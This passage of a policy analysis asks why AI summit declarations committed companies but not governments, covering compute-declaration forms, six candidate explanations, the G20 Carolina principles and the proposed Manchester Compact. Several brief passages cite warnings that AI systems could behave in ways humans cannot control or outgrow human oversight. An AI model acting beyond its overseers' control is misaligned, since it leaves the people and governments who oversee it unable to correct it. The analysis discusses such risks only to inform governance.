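This check is weaker than it looks because manufacturers usually sell to server makers and cloud companies rather than directly to a ministry, and they may treat their customer lists as confidential. Smugglers keep no useful records. A state that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, could also hide domestic sales from foreigners. An agreement would therefore need suppliers, as well as governments, to agree to report.

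#### Rented and shared capacity

The entries on renting are modelled on the plutonium form's lines on ownership. If the US declared that it rented 50,000 chips from Amazon, Amazon could confirm the number. Without these entries, a government could reduce its declared stock to almost nothing by selling its computers to a company and renting them back.

Companies would have to cooperate again, and secret contracts might forbid this. Cloud customers also often buy hours of computing rather than particular chips. The form could ask for both the average and the peak number of chips in use over the year. A state that rents 100,000 chips for three months could train a large model even though its yearly average would be only 25,000.

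A national total that included private data centres would avoid some of these problems. Under the plutonium guidelines, each government reports in this way on material "under its jurisdiction", whoever owns it. But a total for compute would obscure the state's share, as China's figure for national computing capacity does, so states would need to give a separate figure for the compute they control.

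#### What the computers do

Outsiders can check hardware much more easily than they can check how it is used. A chip running a weapons simulation looks the same from outside as one running a weather forecast, and electricity readings can't reliably distinguish the two. Only detailed records from inside the data centre could support the shares in entry 8, and the operator could alter those records.

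Limiting declarations to civil use, as the plutonium guidelines do, would work less well for compute. A computer can be switched from civil to military work with one command, while moving plutonium from a civil store to a weapons plant takes guards, vehicles and paperwork. A civil-only declaration would also leave out nuclear weapons computers such as El Capitan, even though the US government has already published its specifications.

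The entry on training runs is the closest equivalent to a launch notice. States could report the largest run of the past year, or give notice before starting any run above an agreed size, such as 10^25 FLOP. However, satellites cannot observe a training run, so other states would have nothing to check the notice against.

Outsiders could still calculate an upper limit from the hardware. At 40% of its rated speed, Isambard-AI could perform just under 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a full year, so a UK report of a 10^26 FLOP run on that machine alone would almost certainly be wrong. But if the UK concealed a large run and reported none, which is the more dangerous case, outsiders could not disprove the report.

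#### Classified machines

Governments would most resist the entry on classified computing capacity. It could be easier to accept if they reported only a broad range, such as 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP per second, and no locations. This would reveal little about any particular agency, but other states could still tell whether a government's secret computers could train a frontier model or only a small one.

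Outsiders could not verify the figure, and a government that wanted to hide a large project would choose a lower range. But that would be a false statement to other governments, and thousands of builders, engineers and suppliers could recognise it as false. At present, a government can stay silent about its classified computers without misleading anyone.

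## Why governments committed companies and not themselves

No negotiator appears to have publicly explained why the summit texts contain no commitments about governments' own conduct. Ministers have explained some related decisions, such as inviting China to Bletchley or refusing to sign in Paris. The reasons for the omission have to be inferred, and at least six explanations are plausible. They could all be true, but each implies something different about what governments would do.

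| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main reason |
|---|---|
| Companies had the frontier models | The texts would start to cover states as states acquired large computers and models |
| Secrecy was the price of wide signature | Small groups of allies would promise more about themselves than large groups |
| Governments see themselves as regulators | They would set rules for their own AI at home, but not make promises abroad |
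| Nobody could check state promises | States would promise the things that outsiders can check |
| Military AI had its own forums | The gap would affect only military AI |
| Company pledges are quick | States would follow with slower commitments of their own |

### What governments said in Paris and New Delhi

When the UK declined to sign in Paris, a government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The complaint was about the threat AI poses to the country rather than how British agencies use it. Three days after the summit ended, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

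A year later the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although it says very little about security. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) quotes the line "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If thin treatment of national security was a good reason to refuse the first text, it seems an equally good reason to refuse the second. Some commentators suspected the UK of following Washington, which would fit both decisions, but the government did not give that as a reason.

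The American position has been more consistent. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the US refused to sign. In New Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the US totally rejected global governance of AI, and the US then endorsed a declaration that set up none. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* sums up the policy as "yes to voluntary coordination". Before a G20 meeting in September 2026, the US asked the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that Washington was objecting to bodies that could write rules, not proposing rules it would prefer.

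A government with that view would be very unlikely to agree to report on its own models to an international body. But American officials were talking about regulation of the industry, so their views on commitments covering federal AI have to be inferred.

China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The South China Morning Post reported that at Bletchley its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available on open-source terms. This was mainly a request for access to what others had built. But two weeks before that summit, China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which urged all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent in developing and using military AI. So China was willing to include a general statement about states' own conduct, at least in a document it had written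 itself.

### Companies had the frontier models

In 2023 a few private companies made the most capable AI models, so the hosts of a summit on the dangers of those models would naturally turn to those companies for commitments. It would have seemed odd for Kenya, or even the UK, to promise to test a frontier model it didn't have.

Governments also depended on companies to tell them what was coming. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, reported that a well-regarded delegate from the private sector expected systems to emerge between 2025 and 2030 that might behave in ways humans could not easily control. Governments still relied on companies three years later. Before Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to MPs about AI in November 2026, he called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research.

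This explains the Bletchley text well but the later ones poorly. By February 2026 the US, the EU and India were all putting public money into large computers or models, yet governments promised less in New Delhi than they had at Bletchley. State laboratories are still behind the leading companies, so drafters may have seen no urgent need to commit governments.

A government can make promises about frontier models without building one. For example, it can promise to test the models it buys. Governments also find it easier to give up something they don't have. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons on the Moon, two years before anyone had walked on it. Governments had no frontier models of their own in 2023, which could just as well have been a reason to make commitments early, while they had nothing to give up.

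### Secrecy was the price of wide signature

This explanation assumes that governments with classified AI programmes would have rejected any clause that limited or exposed them, and that the hosts wanted those governments' signatures more than the clause.

Good evidence supports the second premise. According to the British Foreign Policy Group (BFPG, 2023), the UK insisted on inviting China despite reported objections from other countries and unease in parliament. The group considered bringing everyone together the summit's singular success. The Carnegie Endowment called the outcome "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement" for much the same reason.

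Chinese officials attended both days at Bletchley, but the South China Morning Post notes that they were not invited to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks. Governments that would not discuss those risks with China in public were unlikely to tell it about their classified models.

The first premise has no comparable support. No draft seems to have come to light that shows the US or China striking out a host's proposed clause on state programmes, so the motive remains undocumented.

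The lists of signatories are weak evidence that China's presence was not the obstacle. Allies meeting without China, at the G7 in 2023 and as a group of ten countries and the EU at Seoul, promised nothing about their own AI. But the US, which probably has the most to hide, was in both groups. China signed in Paris, where the US did not. At least one of the two therefore backed each of the six government texts, and either could have been the one to object.

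Secrecy is a poor explanation for why governments did not commit themselves on civil AI. A welfare office could promise to test its chatbot without revealing state secrets. Even for military AI, secrecy is a stronger reason to refuse inspections and detailed declarations than to refuse a general promise like the one China endorsed in The Hague in 2023.

### Governments see themselves as regulators

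Ministers' own statements best fit the explanation that companies need outside rules because they answer to shareholders, whereas governments already answer to voters, parliaments and courts. Ministers often talk this way. In September 2026 Burnham said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Two months later he said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future.

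President Trump has expressed a more extreme version of this view. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) quotes his September post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That makes the head of government the safeguard and leaves open who would protect the public from the government.

Governments that see themselves as regulators might still regulate their own departments, and some have. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that fell short. That October, the Biden administration added a framework for national security agencies that banned some uses. American officials were therefore willing to bind their own agencies with rules far more detailed than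 anything in the summit texts. But they did so through domestic policy, which a later government can rewrite without explaining itself to anyone abroad. The Trump administration replaced the March 2024 rules in April 2025.

The UK's response to a recent cyberattack shows how easily governments impose rules on others before themselves. In late November 2026 an attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The government promised to pass a bill with tougher security rules for essential services and data centres, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should apply to government services. However, the essential services include health, which is largely public in the UK, so the bill would already bind part of the state.

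Ministers may not have thought of making promises about their own AI because they were thinking as regulators, but that doesn't justify leaving such promises out. Many governments own airlines, and those airlines still follow international safety rules. An outside commitment would be most useful when a government both regulates and builds AI, because it then has a conflict of interest.

### Nobody could check state promises

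An agreement that nobody can check puts governments that keep their word at a disadvantage to those that don't. Before the Bletchley summit, Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. She was arguing against inviting China, not against state commitments, but a government that shared her view would have little reason to restrict its own programme in exchange for a Chinese promise.

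Some specialists advise against trying for such a deal now. Presidents Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that these talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than an arms-control-style negotiation. The talks would cover cyber threats, AI help with weapons, and unreliable systems, but not export controls or access to American models.

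Even a government that signed a commitment in good faith could struggle to find out whether its own agencies were keeping it. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution that combines the skill to evaluate models with authority over national security. The officials who know how to test a model may therefore be unable to make an intelligence agency hand one over.

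Still, governments accepted company promises at Seoul that they could not check, and six months later the US and China exchanged unverifiable statements on nuclear decisions. Some state promises would also be easy to check. Outsiders can see whether a ministry has published test results for a benefits system and can estimate the number of chips at a large public data centre. If verification had been the main worry, governments could have started with promises like these.

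### Military AI had its own forums

Diplomats could discuss military AI elsewhere. South Korea co-hosted an AI summit in May 2024 and a conference on military AI that September. A country about to negotiate one text on military AI has a practical reason to avoid starting the same argument in another. The footnote limiting the Paris statement to civil AI is the closest thing to written evidence that drafters wanted to keep the two subjects separate.

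Sensitive subjects also have unofficial channels. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing that has run since October 2019. Participants can test ideas there before their governments have settled on a position. Brookings attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, since both sides recognise that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict.

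These reasons might justify leaving out armies, but they do not explain why the commitments also omit tax offices, public hospitals and civilian laboratories, which no military forum covers. Dividing the work between AI summits and military forums also leaves a gap for frontier models trained by defence ministries, since the military texts are better suited to narrow systems.

### Company pledges are quick

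A chief executive can sign a pledge without asking a parliament, so companies can commit quickly. In autumn 2026 King Charles invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. Two months later Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten principles on human control, honesty and the environment, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

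The White House moved faster. On 29 September President Trump hosted representatives of the main American AI companies and published a voluntary accord that six of them had signed, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) takes its headline from the phrase that best describes the accord's status. By early December a White House task force had agreed deadlines with the companies:

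- internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026
- internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027

LaCasse notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

Legislation takes longer than company commitments, and governments sometimes choose to delay it. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the UK wants common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from MPs for stronger domestic oversight.

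Speed is a good reason to choose pledges over treaties, but a much weaker reason to seek them from companies rather than governments, because a government can also make a non-binding promise without going through parliament. EU member states cleared the Paris statement in a two-day written procedure, and adding a sentence about ministries' own AI would have required no further legal formalities.

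Commitments on governments' own use of AI might have required much more internal negotiation. A chief executive can speak for a whole company, whereas a technology minister would need agreement from the defence, interior and health ministries before promising anything about their systems. The UK government has had trouble agreeing even on rules for others. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes it as struggling to decide how far regulation should go and which risks it should address. It is unknown whether such difficulties kept commitments on governments' own conduct out of any summit text.

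### Criticism and defence of the company-first approach

The most common published criticism of the summits is that the commitments are vague and voluntary. Before the New Delhi text came out, analysts told reporters that concrete commitments were unlikely, given the vague promises of earlier summits. Fewer critics have asked why governments left themselves out, although the House of Lords committee came close when it complained that Bletchley had not covered defence.

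The argument against leaving governments out is that a model's dangerous abilities don't depend on who owns it, so commitments that cover only companies don't address the same danger in models owned by governments.

Leaving governments out of the commitments could also weaken the companies' promises. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety plans depend on what competitors do. If a government started a large project of its own with no published limits, a company could cite it as another competitor that hadn't agreed to slow down. Governments also lose some authority when they ask companies for openness that their own agencies don't practise.

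Defenders of the company-first approach can answer that it dealt with the models that existed and produced twelve company frameworks that a ministry can now copy from when writing its own. A vague promise by a state might do harm by letting a government advertise its AI as safe without showing evidence. States were also already partly accountable, because courts can stop an unlawful benefits system and voters can remove the government that bought it.

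Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also defends voluntary commitments in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He considers the White House accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Supporting self-regulation for companies doesn't justify leaving governments out, and libertarians have particular reason to want limits on what governments do with powerful AI.

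The practical defence was convincing in 2023 but is less so now. Starting with companies makes sense if governments commit themselves next, but after four summits they have set no date for doing so. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could produce serious international change if governments prepare for it. It recommends drafting treaty frameworks in advance that states could adopt quickly, along with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Drafters could include state-run systems in those frameworks now, before an accident makes some government defensive about its own programme.

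### The G20's Carolina principles

Diplomats can write an AI text that asks governments to act, and they did so in September 2026. At the end of a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the G20 agreed on the Carolina principles for emerging technology. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), governments should:

- invest in basic research
- help turn discoveries into commercial products
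- promote the adoption of new technologies
- rely on existing rules for each sector where they can, and write new ones only for problems that are really new

Kratsios gave drone deliveries as an example of the last, because aviation rules were not written for large numbers of them. He also spoke about using AI in government services, so a government that follows the principles may well use more AI itself. The principles encourage "trusted" adoption, but IANS's list includes no call for governments to test a system before relying on it.

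US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 members had agreed. Canada had entered the meeting wanting more emphasis on public trust and safety. The G20 cannot enforce the agreement, but Stan observes that national governments cite the group's language when they act at home. The agreement shows that the US and China can both accept a text addressed to states when it is about growth.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

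The UK takes over the G20 presidency after the leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026. On 30 November Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Associated Press reports that he hopes members will sign it at a summit in November 2027.

He was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which he read to the committee. The institute believes, though it is highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

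The Compact has no text yet, only four principles. They appear in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham's spoken version is in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by one of the MPs who questioned him.

| Principle | Who would have to act | Would it cover AI that a government builds or runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Not specified | Yes, on a plain reading |
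| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Developers | Only if public bodies count as developers |
| Independent checks | Developers, with outside experts checking them | Only if public bodies count as developers |
| Beneficial use | Not specified in the announcement; developers in Burnham's answer | Unclear, because it depends on who counts as a "bad actor" |

The first principle is the most promising basis for a commitment by governments on their own conduct. Burnham wants control "at every level", and the announcement's central sentence, "humans must always retain control over AI systems", makes no exception for systems used by armies or ministries. A government that promised this would have to control its own AI. But the G20 could also affirm the principle without anyone promising to apply it, as governments did at Bletchley.

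Under the second principle, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks. When the developer is a state, this has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, because the government would be reporting to itself. The duty to inform the public would still have some value if the system wasn't classified.

For the third, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. The AI Security Institute could do this at a company, but it would not be independent at a British government laboratory. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which suggests that governments could check each other's models. British experts could check a Canadian government model, for instance, and Canadian experts a British one. Few countries have the staff for this. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year,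 roughly an eighth of the British budget.

The fourth principle would keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors". Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors. Every government is likely to consider itself a good actor.

#### Reactions and prospects

In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski 2026, Chatham House) argued that the UK could lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needed the US and China to join. Committee member Liam Byrne welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would go along with them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories were worried about the pace and thought governments should intervene.

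Washington looks hard to win over. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings that it could threaten humanity's existence a "HOAX". Burnham still presents the UK as an "honest broker" between the US, China and the EU. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, divisions within the British government are another obstacle, and the UK is expected to begin by seeking agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI.

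Standards may be the easiest way to extend the commitments to governments, because the same tests work on government and company models. But a broker who needs both the US and China to sign has the same reason the Bletchley hosts had to avoid raising the two countries' secret programmes.

The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of the proposed standards before the Miami summit. If they cover models that public bodies develop and the final Compact does not, that will be evidence that governments removed such a commitment during the negotiations. If the proposed standards mention only companies, it is more likely that the British drafters never proposed a commitment for public bodies.
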